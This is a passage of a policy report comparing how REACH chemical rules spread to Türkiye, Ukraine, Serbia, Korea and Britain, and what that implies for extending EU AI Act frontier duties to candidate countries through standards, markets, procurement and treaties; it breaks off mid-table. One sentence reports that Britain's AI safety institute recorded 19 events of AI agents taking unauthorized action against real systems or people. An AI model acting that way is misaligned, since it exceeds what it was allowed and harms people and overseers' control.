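The EEA Joint Committee added REACH to the EEA Agreement in March 2008. It took effect in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway that June, a year after it did in the EU and in time for the first filing window. A Norwegian company files with ECHA, as a Danish one does, so it doesn't have to deal with a second register or pay for the same studies twice.

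When the Commission grants an authorisation, the three governments adopt matching decisions in their own names. The same method could work for some of the AI Office's decisions. REACH was easier for the drafters, though, because national authorities enforce it and ECHA cannot fine companies.

### Türkiye copied the text in 2017 and is still collecting the data

Türkiye published its copy, KKDIK, on 23 June 2017, and it took effect six months later. According to Bilgin's *KKDİK'te Yapılan Değişiklikler ve Uygulama Yol Haritası*, it keeps the one-tonne threshold, the same four parts and the principle of "no data, no market". The Ministry of Environment, Urbanization and Climate Change also translated ECHA's handbook on preparing dossiers and adapted it to Turkish practice (*Kayıt ve PPORD dosyalarının hazırlanması*, 2022).

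All registrations were originally due on 31 December 2023. The EU had spread its own deadlines over eight years. With less than three months to go, lead registrants were behind with their dossiers and licensing the data was taking a long time, according to Chemical Industry Journal's *KKDIK registrations* (2023). Officials told companies in September that they had no plans to postpone. On 23 December, eight days before the deadline, the government postponed it. The National Law Review gives the new dates:

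- 31 December 2026 for substances of at least 1,000 tonnes a year, and for smaller amounts of the most hazardous ones;
- 31 December 2028 for 100 to 1,000 tonnes;
- 31 December 2030 for 1 to 100 tonnes.

This did not solve the problem. In March 2026 the ministry let companies file temporary registrations on their own, because many substances still had no lead registrant and companies were struggling to get data (CRAD's *Executive Summary Regarding March Announcements from MoEUCC Regarding KKDİK Registrations* (2026)). A company could leave gaps if it explained them. The ministry accepts "disproportionate cost sharing" and confidentiality as reasons for not using a lead registrant's dossier, according to its notice as translated in CRAD's *Announcements from MoEUCC regarding KKDİK registrations* (2026).

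Since 1 October 2026, a company has needed at least a temporary registration to make or import a covered substance in Türkiye. Companies with full dossiers due this month can ask to extend the deadline by two years, to 31 December 2028 (*Kimyasal Kayıt Sistemi'nde Ek Süre Talebi Dönemi Başladı* (2026)). Some of the first full dossiers could arrive 11 years after the regulation took effect. In the EU, the first were due three and a half years after its regulation took effect.

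The obstacle to registering a chemical in Turkey is the cost of buying the right to use other companies' studies, not the state's fees. In 2026 a large company filing alone pays the state between 6,412 and 96,990 lira per substance, or about €130 to €1,900, according to ChemRadar's *Turkey KKDIK 2026* (2026). ECHA charges more than €30,000 for the largest tonnage.

KKDIK does not give Turkish exporters access to the EU market either. A substance made in Türkiye and sold in Germany still needs an EU registration, which the German importer or a representative in the EU has to obtain.

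### Ukraine postponed its copy, and Serbia left out the dossiers

Ukraine adopted its version, UA-REACH, on 23 July 2024, and it took effect on 26 January 2025 (Wen, in *Ukraine REACH*, 2024). The threshold is again one tonne. Companies had a year to pre-register, or tell the authorities which substances they intend to register. On 5 December 2025, seven weeks before the deadline, the government moved it to 26 January 2027 (Ricardo, *Deadlines extended*, 2026). Full registration of the most hazardous substances is now due on 1 October 2028 (TKSD, *Ukraine REACH Final Registration Deadlines Extended*, 2025).

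The American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine had warned that the old dates threatened chemical imports and the spring sowing season. Businesses also asked the government to wait until 2030 or until the necessary infrastructure existed, according to EcoPolitic's *Risks in the implementation of the REACH and CLP European regulations*. Their concern about infrastructure was justified, since the draft procedure for the state register of chemical substances was still open for comment in June 2026, months after the original pre-registration deadline (Freyr, 2026).

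Serbia copied only part of REACH. Its 2009 chemicals law requires companies to enter chemicals in a national register from 100 kilograms a year, a tenth of the EU threshold. Companies report each substance's identity, quantity and their own classification of it, but don't have to submit a REACH dossier of test results. The law also set up a chemicals agency, but the government closed it in 2012 and gave its work to a ministry. Montenegro's 2017 chemicals law likewise focuses on classification, labelling and restrictions, and apparently leaves full registration to ECHA after accession.

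These smaller copies resemble the minimal alignment that Krivokapić and Muftić recommend for laws that Brussels enforces. They give the authorities an inventory of what is on the market and avoid Türkiye's repeated deadlines, but they don't provide the evidence the authorities would need to judge a disputed substance themselves.

### Korea copied REACH without any prospect of joining

Korea passed its chemicals law, K-REACH, in 2013, and it took effect on 1 January 2015. In 2011, investigators linked a series of deaths to disinfectants that people put in their home humidifiers. K-REACH is a better example of lesson-drawing than of external incentives, because Korea had a failure at home to fix and could draw on an existing EU law.

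Korea adopted the system in stages. The first version required registration of 510 existing substances by mid-2018. An amendment then extended the duty to all existing substances in volumes of one tonne or more a year, with deadlines running to 2030. Companies that notified the authorities by 30 June 2019 could use the later deadlines, and they notified about 16,700 substances.

Korea was stricter than the EU on new substances until 1 January 2025, when it raised its registration threshold from 0.1 tonnes to the EU's one tonne, according to CIRS Group. Labcorp, a testing company, calls K-REACH closely aligned with REACH but more reliant on animal data. It advises registrants to check how they may use the data they buy. Korean companies therefore face the same data problem as Turkish ones, but they have had more time to deal with it.

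### Why a country cannot copy ECHA's files

ECHA publishes summaries of the hazards of each registered substance. The full studies usually belong to the companies that paid for them, and a letter of access bought for the EU does not normally cover Türkiye or Korea. REACH lets ECHA share confidential information with a foreign government that has a chemicals cooperation agreement with the EU. This would help a regulator check a dossier, but it would not give an importer the right to use another company's study.

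Britain offers the best estimate of what this costs, because it had to build its own version of a system it had just left. That version, UK REACH, began on 1 January 2021. According to the environment department's *Consultation on Extending the UK REACH Transitional Registration Submission Deadlines*, EU registrations for substances sold in Britain did not pass to the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Companies have to register the substances again.

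Defra estimated in its *Consultation on UK REACH* that acquiring the EU hazard data would cost about £2 billion by 2030. The chemical distributors' association said in Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH ATRm* that industry had paid more than half a billion pounds for its EU registrations before Brexit. The second registration could therefore cost up to four times as much. Defra also feared that companies would withdraw substances from the British market instead of paying.

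The government has postponed the deadlines three times since leaving the EU, most recently to 2029–2031. It also plans to let companies submit "hazard conclusions", the results that ECHA already publishes, without buying the studies behind them. The government estimates that its new model will cut the cost by around 70 per cent (Intertek 2026), which would leave about £600 million. Industry still expects to pay more than £500 million, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH reform falls short as industry warns of £500m+ compliance bill*.

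Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental groups, objects that a regulator with only the studies' conclusions cannot credibly reach different ones. Defra replied in April 2026 that Britain decides its official hazard classifications in a separate process, which draws on a broad range of evidence. It also said it would depart from EU decisions only for compelling reasons. The missing studies therefore matter less, but only because Britain now intends to follow the EU in most cases. If the regulator wanted to disagree and asked for the full data, the cost of providing it would return.

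Britain has an experienced regulator and a large chemicals market, so the British case shows that weak administration alone can't explain the delays in the candidate countries Türkiye and Ukraine.

| Where | In force | Threshold | First full dossiers due | Main difference from REACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | June 2007 | 1 tonne | November 2010 | – |
| EEA | June 2008 | 1 tonne | November 2010 | None for companies, which file with ECHA |
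| Serbia | 2009 law | 100 kg | Never | No test dossiers |
| Korea | January 2015 | 1 tonne; 0.1 for new substances until 2025 | June 2018 | Only 510 existing substances at first |
| Türkiye | December 2017 | 1 tonne | December 2023, now 2026, or 2028 on request | Temporary registrations with gaps |
| Britain | January 2021 | 1 tonne | 2023, now 2029 | Conclusions without the studies, as planned |
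| Ukraine | January 2025 | 1 tonne | 2026, now October 2028 | Later deadlines |

### What changed on the day Croatia joined

Croatia is the only country to have joined the EU since REACH took effect, so the evidence on how accession affects chemicals registration comes from one country. The 2004 entrants joined three years before REACH took effect, and Bulgaria and Romania joined five months before.

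Croatian companies could not register with ECHA before accession on 1 July 2013. Pirnar's slides from a March 2013 workshop in Zagreb show that companies would have read-only access to the filing system from 1 April, but that ECHA's software would reject any submission until accession. They then had six months to pre-register. Substances whose EU deadlines had already passed needed a full dossier by 1 July 2014, and the rest had until 2018, as elsewhere in the EU.

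The accession treaty therefore gave companies a year to do what others in the EU had done over five or six years. They filed directly with ECHA and could join existing groups of registrants and buy into their dossiers, so they did not have to convert a Croatian register into an EU one. The first deadline came a month after accession, when companies had to notify ECHA of how they classified their substances. Twelve companies sent more than 3,000 notifications by then (1cc (2013)).

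The Croatian state kept a smaller role. *Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restrictions of Chemicals*, from Croatia's Ministry of Economy, names the health ministry as the competent authority and requires safety data sheets in Croatian. EU pre-accession money had paid for the Zagreb workshop, where ECHA staff trained people to use the software (ECHA 2013). For a country about to join the EU, this training was probably more useful than a national register that would have lasted only a few years.

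### The UN's labels spread without a bloc

The skull and crossbones on a bottle of pesticide follows the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), which the UN first published in 2003. The GHS sets criteria for how flammable, toxic or otherwise hazardous a substance is, and matches each level of hazard with a symbol and standard wording. No treaty obliges a country to use it.

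More than 70 countries have adopted the UN's Globally Harmonized System for classifying and labelling chemicals, at least in part. The EU did so in 2008, the United States in 2012 and Türkiye in 2013. Ukraine approved its version in May 2024, two months before it approved UA-REACH.

The GHS is much easier to copy than REACH. Companies classify a substance from whatever evidence exists, so the system does not require new tests or a central file. The product's label shows the classification. Countries can also choose which types of hazard to include, and exporters have a reason to support the system because they would rather print one label than several.

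Copies of the law have still diverged. The EU has added hazard classes of its own, which Britain has not yet adopted. Ukraine also postponed part of its classification rules, moving the deadline for notifying the authorities of classifications from 15 November 2025 to 6 December 2026. That notification is an EU addition to the UN system, and it is again the part that needs a central file.

The UN system only describes hazards and does not require companies to investigate them, so a substance that nobody has tested may carry no warning. A shared format for describing the dangerous capabilities of AI models could spread in the same way, but it would not require developers to run evaluations.

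### Would a national register of AI models have the same trouble?

Who has to file matters most. A frontier developer owns its evaluations, so it could send a second country the safety documents it had already written for the EU, without negotiating with rival companies or buying studies. In this respect, a register of models, such as the one Serbia plans, should be much cheaper to fill than a register of chemicals.

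That advantage disappears if the law puts the duty on someone else. Suppose a Ukrainian company that imports an American model, or builds a product on one, has to register the model. It would need the developer's test results, just as a Turkish importer needs a European company's toxicity studies, and the developer could refuse to share them or charge for them.

Companies that adapt open-weight models could be in the same position. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A national law that copied the EU rules without this guidance could require a start-up to produce training records it does not have.

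Even a developer that files willingly may not send the most useful evidence, such as how much a model helps with building weapons and how the company protects the weights from theft. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have a confidentiality arrangement. Without one, a national office would depend on what the developer chose to send or publish. It would then have conclusions it could not check, much as environmental groups fear the British regulator will.

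A developer could also avoid a small candidate country's market. Defra worried that companies would stop selling some chemicals even in Britain, which has about ten times as many people as Serbia. The risk is greatest if the candidate's register requires evaluations in a national format, because the developer would then have to do new work for a small market.

A candidate country could avoid most of this by accepting the developer's EU notification as its registration and asking only for a local contact and a copy of any public safety report. This register would be cheap, and the supervisor would know which models people in the country use. To check those models independently, the country would also need a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission and staff who can interpret the results.

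## Compare accession with standards, markets, procurement and bilateral deals

Once European standard-setters publish their standard on AI risk management, Serbia will have to adopt it word for word, even if it has not yet passed an AI law. This duty comes from Serbia's membership of a standards body, not from its accession talks. AI rules also spread through the incentive to sell in the EU market, public procurement, deals between governments and an international treaty, and several of these can affect one applicant at once.

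These channels can be compared by whom each one reaches, how firmly it binds them, how fast it works, who enforces it, and whether it can spread frontier safety duties.

Accession reaches ten applicant countries and any company that sells there, but EU rules, including frontier safety duties, apply in full only from the day a country joins. The process is slow, as the median applicant took 6.7 years to copy the GDPR. Before entry, the EU can only withhold money or progress toward membership.

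### Standards reach Serbia before the law does

A technical standard is an agreed method, for example for testing a toy or keeping records, and companies normally follow it by choice. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, write European standards. CEN's *Implementation of European Standards* requires member national standards institutes to publish each one unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

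As soon as European work on a subject starts, members also agree not to publish a national standard that could endanger it, according to CEN's *Standstill*. Serbia's institute therefore can't write a rival standard on AI risk management while the European one is still a draft. If the European text leaves out something a country needs, its institute has to ask the European committee to add it. If the committee refuses, the institute can publish the extra part itself, as long as it creates no trade barrier.

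CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of the standard EN 18228, lists 34 member countries, made up of the 27 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and three applicants (North Macedonia, Serbia and Türkiye). Türkiye's accession talks are frozen, but its national standards institute must adopt the standard just as Germany's must. Montenegro and Albania are much closer to joining the EU but are not on the list.

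Serbia's standards institute, ISS, was already processing EN 18228 in the spring. ISS's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 7 May as the start of the ballot, describes the planned Serbian text as identical to the European one, and links it to the AI Act by number. A month after the ballot began, the group drafting Serbia's AI law had met only once.

The duty binds only the institute, so a software company in Belgrade can ignore the standard until a law, a contract or a tender refers to it. In the EU, the AI Act is such a law. If a high-risk system meets a harmonised standard (one that the Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal), the authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Commission, the authorities then have to prove that a system does not conform. One sentence in Serbia's law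 could give the Serbian version of the standard the same status.

Norway could also have the standard before the law. Its standards institute must publish EN 18228 once the text is final, but the AI Act still needs a decision by the EEA Joint Committee.

Serbia has more say over the standard than over the AI Act, because its standards institute is a full member of CEN and can send experts, comment on drafts and vote on them.

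### Three and a half years for the first standard

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation on the draft went well. The experts then deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this arrangement as exceptional and temporary.

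The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request.

EN 18228 is further behind. Germany's standards institute was collecting comments on the draft until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. CEN normally gives its members about six months to publish a national version, so Serbia's would appear around the autumn of 2027. That is close to the end of 2027, the later of the government's two target dates for its AI law.

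The speed makes the process less open. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her concern matters more in an applicant country, where the text can become a national standard without debate in parliament.

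### The standards cover systems and leave out models

EN 18228 would not bring Article 55's requirements to Serbia. The standard deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from AI systems, and its table of contents has chapters on testing and on monitoring after sale but none on general-purpose models. It requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable.

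The wider programme also concerns AI systems and their providers. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, such as data quality, logging and human oversight, and all of them fall within that scope. For models, the Commission relies on the Code of Practice.

The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission is holding back standards for models so that it can try out the Code first.

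If CEN wrote a standard for evaluating models, Serbia, North Macedonia and Türkiye would have to adopt it like any other. It would reach their national catalogues years before the AI Office had any power there. But developers would have to follow it only if a law or contract required them to.

**ISO/IEC 42001** reaches more countries but binds none of them. This international standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs and improves its management of AI (ISO, 2023). A company can pay a certification firm to audit it and issue a certificate. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the key AI standards in its *One-Day Promotional Seminar on Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2026, ISS closed the vote on a companion standard for certification firms (ISS, 2026).

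A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management the Act requires, which is why it requested EN 18286. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Act, and concludes that companies can reuse the work and evidence but that only harmonised standards give the presumption of conformity.

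The certificate also provides little information about frontier risk. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, but the audit covers how a company manages its AI and does not establish whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

### The Brussels effect and its conditions

An American developer that follows the AI Act because it sells in Germany may also follow it for customers in Albania. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because offering one version of a product is cheaper than offering two. In the *de jure* form, governments elsewhere use the EU's text as a template.

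The theory has five conditions, and AI meets some better than others:

- **A large market.** The EU has about 450 million consumers, so few developers want to lose it.
- **The capacity to regulate.** The AI Office has the legal powers, but they are only four months old.
- **Strict rules.** If the EU's rules were looser than everyone else's, following them would change nothing abroad.
- **Inelasticity.** A company must be unable to escape by moving its activity. AI customers in the EU stay where they are, but a developer can withhold a product from them. In July 2024 Meta kept a new multimodal model out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.
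- **Non-divisibility.** Making one version for the EU and another for everyone else must be impossible or too expensive.

Early forecasts were optimistic. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung thought a *de facto* effect was particularly likely for large US technology companies with high-risk systems. They wrote before ChatGPT came out and before the EU AI Act had a chapter on general-purpose models.

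Crum is more doubtful. He argues that the risks of AI are less well understood than those the GDPR dealt with, and that a few giant firms may not dominate the AI market. He expects regulators to watch each other and copy selectively, with the EU as one influence among several. He also points out that companies need regulation to make customers trust AI. This could help the EU, because companies that want to look trustworthy may choose to follow its rules.

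Unclear rules are harder to copy. In September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May found that many of the issues most important to AI providers were still unresolved.

Few governments have copied the Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru, which has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, and otherwise finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The GDPR gave foreign governments an incentive to copy it, the adequacy decision, which has no equivalent in AI law.

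*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the best test for model duties. It surveys 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions in the survey were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires a model developer to evaluate its model, so two years after the Act entered into force, the *de jure* effect had not carried the central duty in Article 55 to any of them.

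### Can a developer sell one model with different paperwork?

If governments don't copy the model rules, people outside the EU depend on developers applying them everywhere. According to Schwab and colleagues, Joel Christoph argued in April 2026 that this is unlikely. Companies rebuilt their data systems under the GDPR and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But an AI developer can offer the same trained model in every market and change only the documentation, giving European customers a full file and everyone else the legal minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks might require changes to the model itself.

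Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, took the opposite view, arguing that the EU's Code of Practice becomes the global baseline for the companies that sign it. This is because its safety measures apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

They disagree less once the four duties in Article 55 are considered separately:

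- **Evaluation** is hard to divide. A developer tests the model once, and customers everywhere use the model it tested. The results can still stay in Europe.
- **Security** is the hardest to divide. If the developer protects the model's weights from theft, it protects them for everyone.
- **Reducing risk** depends on the method. If the developer trains the model not to help with weapons, every market gets the safer model. If it uses a separate filter that screens requests, it can switch the filter off country by country.
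- **Reporting incidents** is easy to divide. The report goes to the AI Office, and a ministry in Tirana learns of it only if someone passes it on.

A developer may gain from following one EU duty worldwide and another only in Europe, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose training and testing a separate version of a model for other markets costs €30 million a year, while using EU-grade safeguards everywhere loses €10 million a year in sales outside the EU. Keeping one version saves €20 million a year. Suppose also that preparing a shorter set of documents for other countries costs €0.5 million, while sending every regulator the full EU file costs €5 million in legal risk and exposed trade secrets. Keeping the full file in Europe saves €4.5 million.

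Frontier developers, the companies that matter most here, are large and so can best afford to comply separately in each jurisdiction. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* observes that large organisations can easily pay for separate compliance teams, while mid-sized ones must either limit where they operate or accept costly compliance risk.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that the AI Office require every evaluation summary to use one format, stating which model version was tested, what access the testers had and which hazards they covered. A regulator in another country could then decide whether the test was good enough without repeating it. For an applicant country with a small AI authority, access to such summaries would probably be more useful than an evaluation duty of its own that nobody could check.

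Even if developers behave the same way everywhere, the EU may not be the cause. They might be following their own earlier policies or California law. Anthropic and OpenAI published frontier safety policies in 2023, before the EU's AI Act was final. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and uses its own definitions of catastrophic risk and of the incidents developers must report.

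### How the Act reaches firms in four African countries

South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt have no prospect of joining the EU, so whatever pressure the AI Act puts on their companies has nothing to do with accession. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, separate four kinds of exposure:

1. **Legal.** The Act applies directly, for example when a company in Lagos produces credit scores that a European lender uses.
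2. **Contractual.** An EU customer writes requirements into a contract, such as audit rights or a duty to report incidents.
3. **Market access.** Evidence of good AI governance becomes a practical condition for winning EU business.
4. **Supervisory or reputational.** Regulators, investors or a parent company raise questions even where it is unclear that the Act applies.

The comparison applies the same business scenarios to all four countries. A company that sells a credit-scoring system to a European bank may be a provider under the EU AI Act and have to meet its high-risk requirements. A bank in Nairobi that buys a European tool and uses it only in Kenya normally falls outside the Act, though its supplier may still send it documents and impose restrictions. Fraud detection does not count as high-risk merely because a bank uses it. The Act gives no detailed test for when an output is "used"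 in the EU, so companies whose situations fall between these examples cannot be certain whether it covers them.

All four countries have data protection, finance and cybersecurity laws that help companies prepare, but these laws do not determine whether a firm is a provider or which of its systems are high-risk. Contracts can also require more than the law does, and Okoro and Radeljić advise suppliers to negotiate these demands and not to treat them as legal duties.

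The study relies only on laws and documents, so it shows how the pressure could work but doesn't measure how many companies have changed anything. It also treats the main high-risk duties as applying since August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus had postponed them, so the company in Lagos has until December 2027 to comply.

The same four pressures apply to Serbian and Ukrainian suppliers, and they will reach exporters sooner than a national law. They spread duties for high-risk systems effectively because European customers need evidence from their suppliers. They work poorly for frontier duties because a supplier of credit scores has no control over how an American developer tested the model that the supplier's product uses.

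### What a public buyer can require

A government that buys AI can put a safety requirement into the contract without passing a law.

Procurement can impose AI rules quickly, but a new government can also reverse them quickly. In the United States, the White House budget office issued rules for buying AI in September 2024, and a new administration replaced them in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-22, which covers tenders from about October 2025. Agencies must write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks, and suppliers may not train public models on non-public government data without consent. A December 2025 memorandum also requires suppliers of language models to provide documents such as model cards and commit to principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

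These rules changed what suppliers hand over and how they may use government data. The memorandum on language models also shows that a buyer can set terms about a model's behaviour. Neither memorandum requires developers to test for the dangerous capabilities that Article 55 covers.

**Japan** mostly changed who makes decisions about AI in government. In its 2025 guideline on generative AI, the government told each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and refer higher-risk projects to an expert board, and it gave officials checklists for buying and contracting. It issued version 2.0 on 12 June 2026. Schwab and colleagues class the guideline as soft law, so a ministry that departs from it breaks no statute.

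**The EU's model contract clauses**, updated in March 2025, would be the easiest for an applicant to use. They are voluntary, and one version turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into contract terms. A hospital in Albania could put them in its next tender and bind a supplier to them before the same duties take effect in the EU.

An applicant could go further and buy only products whose underlying model comes from a developer that follows the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Developers that have already signed would have no new work to do, so even a small buyer could ask for this. The requirement would exclude some suppliers, since Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. EU procurement law, which applicants must also adopt, requires such terms to relate to the purchase and treat bidders equally, so the tender should also accept equivalent evidence.

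A term like this would apply only to what the state buys. The contracting authority would have to enforce it, usually by withholding payment or ending the contract, and few hospitals would notice if a developer dropped one of its evaluations.

### Agreements between safety institutes

In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. They agreed to build common testing methods, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. By the end of the year they had jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the developers' cooperation.

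No applicant could have done this alone, and no accession procedure has produced anything comparable. But the institutes could only publish their findings. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on what it finds.

The findings can still be serious. According to the same survey, Britain's institute recorded 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. A regulator that only reads a developer's paperwork might never learn of such events.

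Countries cooperate more widely through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, with the UK as coordinator in 2026. None of the ten EU applicants is a member. Kenya belongs without having a frontier developer or a rich economy, so Ukraine or Serbia could reasonably ask to join. After accession, the AI Office would represent them.

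The network has not yet worked out how members can reuse each other's results. Christoph points out that without agreed methods, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore can't simply rely on a report written for the AI Office. Agreements also depend on the priorities of the governments behind them. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in the name of its own. Both changes signalled new priorities, and no partner had a treaty right to object.

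### The EU's partnerships and Washington's deals

The EU signed digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea in 2022 and with Singapore and Canada in 2023. These are political commitments to cooperate on subjects such as AI, chips and data, and ministers meet regularly. The partnership with Singapore has gone furthest on AI safety. In November 2024 the EU and Singapore signed an administrative arrangement to exchange information, test jointly and work on standards. None of the four partnerships requires a partner to adopt the AI Act.

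In May 2025, EU and African Union ministers committed to aligning their AI governance frameworks. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* calls this commitment more ambitious than earlier texts but adds that the two sides still need a concrete roadmap with milestones.

American deals have pushed toward lighter rules. According to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*, the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's safety mandate in January 2025 and told agencies to avoid rules that might impede innovation. The US then signed technology deals with Britain that September and with Japan and South Korea in October, in which the partners agreed to promote "pro-innovation" AI policies. The deals also continued cooperation between safety institutes, so they aren't simply deregulatory.

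Bilateral deals have had modest results. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 as planned, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines. The US suspended its deal with Britain in December 2025 because of other trade disputes. Because that deal was non-binding, it gave the US little control over British AI law and did not prevent the US from suspending it.

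Trade agreements can bind more tightly. Malaysia's October 2025 agreement with the US committed it to consult the US before entering a new digital trade agreement that would endanger essential American interests. An EU applicant that accepted such a clause could come into conflict with the EU.

The EU promised in an August 2025 joint statement with the US to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Three months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Crum attributes the Commission's earlier thoughts of a pause to American pressure combined with similar signals from European companies and politicians. The official reason for the postponement was that standards were late. The Omnibus left Article 55 alone, although that article applies mainly to American companies, which suggests that the pressure has not so far changed the duties on frontier models.

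Accession limits how far an applicant can accommodate the US. New members have to bring their treaties into line with EU law. In 2003 the US, the Commission and eight future member states agreed on how to change American investment treaties that conflicted with it. An applicant that had promised the US not to regulate AI models would likewise have to change that commitment before it could join.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

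The Council of Europe, which also produced Convention 108 on data protection, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties to the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Four of the ten applicants had signed the convention by mid-2025. Georgia and Moldova signed on the first day, and Montenegro and Ukraine signed later. Signing only obliges a state not to undermine the convention while it decides whether to ratify. No state had ratified by then, and the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. The Council of Europe publishes the current list of signatures and ratifications under treaty number 225.

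The reach outside Europe is uneven. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the text, five of them Latin American and none from Africa, according to Schwab and colleagues. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

The convention is firmer than most trade-bloc clauses on AI because its parties "shall" adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, but each state chooses the measures. States must cover their public authorities. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's rules or take other steps toward the same aims. The convention exempts national security and most research done before a system is ready for use. It sets no computing threshold and does not require anyone to test a model or secure its weights. States report to a conference of the parties, and the convention gives no court or agency the power to fine a developer.

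A country could therefore ratify the convention without any equivalent of Article 55. The EU has also signed it, and if the EU ratifies, the convention will become part of the acquis and applicants will have to comply when they join, whether or not they signed it themselves. The Commission plans to implement it inside the EU mainly through the AI Act, which already goes further on models.

### The answers side by side

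Several of these channels are strongest when combined with accession. An applicant's law can give a European standard legal force, and its public buyers can borrow contract terms from the Act. Before a country joins, its main protection against frontier risks probably comes from safety work that developers cannot limit to particular markets, but the country has no right to any of that work.

| Channel | Whom it reaches | How binding | How fast | Who enforces | Frontier safety duties |
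|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accession | Ten applicants | Fully on joining, loosely before | Years; median 6.7 for the GDPR | Commission and member governments; then also the AI Office and EU courts | Yes, from the day of joining |
| European standards | Institutes in 34 countries, including three applicants | Binding on institutes, voluntary for companies | 41 months from request to first harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC; courts only if a law refers to the standard | Not yet; the current ones cover systems |
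| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary | Available since 2023 | Private certifiers | No |
| Brussels effect | Developers that sell in the EU, and their customers elsewhere | No duty outside the EU | As soon as a developer changes its model | AI Office, for the EU market only | Partly: testing and security, but not reports |
| Customer contracts | Suppliers to EU companies | Binding on the supplier | One contract at a time | The customer | Hardly |
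| Public procurement | Suppliers to the state | Binding by contract | Months, and as quick to reverse | The public buyer | Possible, but the rules described here have none |
| Safety-institute agreements | Members, and developers that cooperate | Voluntary | Joint tests within eight months | Nobody | Tests, but no duties |
| EU digital partnerships | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada | Political commitment | Years | Nobody | No |
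| US technology and trade deals | Partner governments | Mostly political; some trade clauses bind | Months | The US, through trade pressure | No; they favour lighter rules |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify; four applicants had signed by mid-2025 | Binding after ratification, with wide choice of means | No ratifications in the first nine months | Conference of the parties; no fines | No |

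## Estimate how far frontier safety duties can travel this way

Accession is the only one of these channels that brings all of Article 55 with it. Whether that makes powerful models safer depends on how many more developers it would bind, how much it would enlarge the EU market, and who would check compliance in the new member states.

### Count the developers first

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, has listed 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Sorted by the developer's home country, they look like this:

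| Home country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
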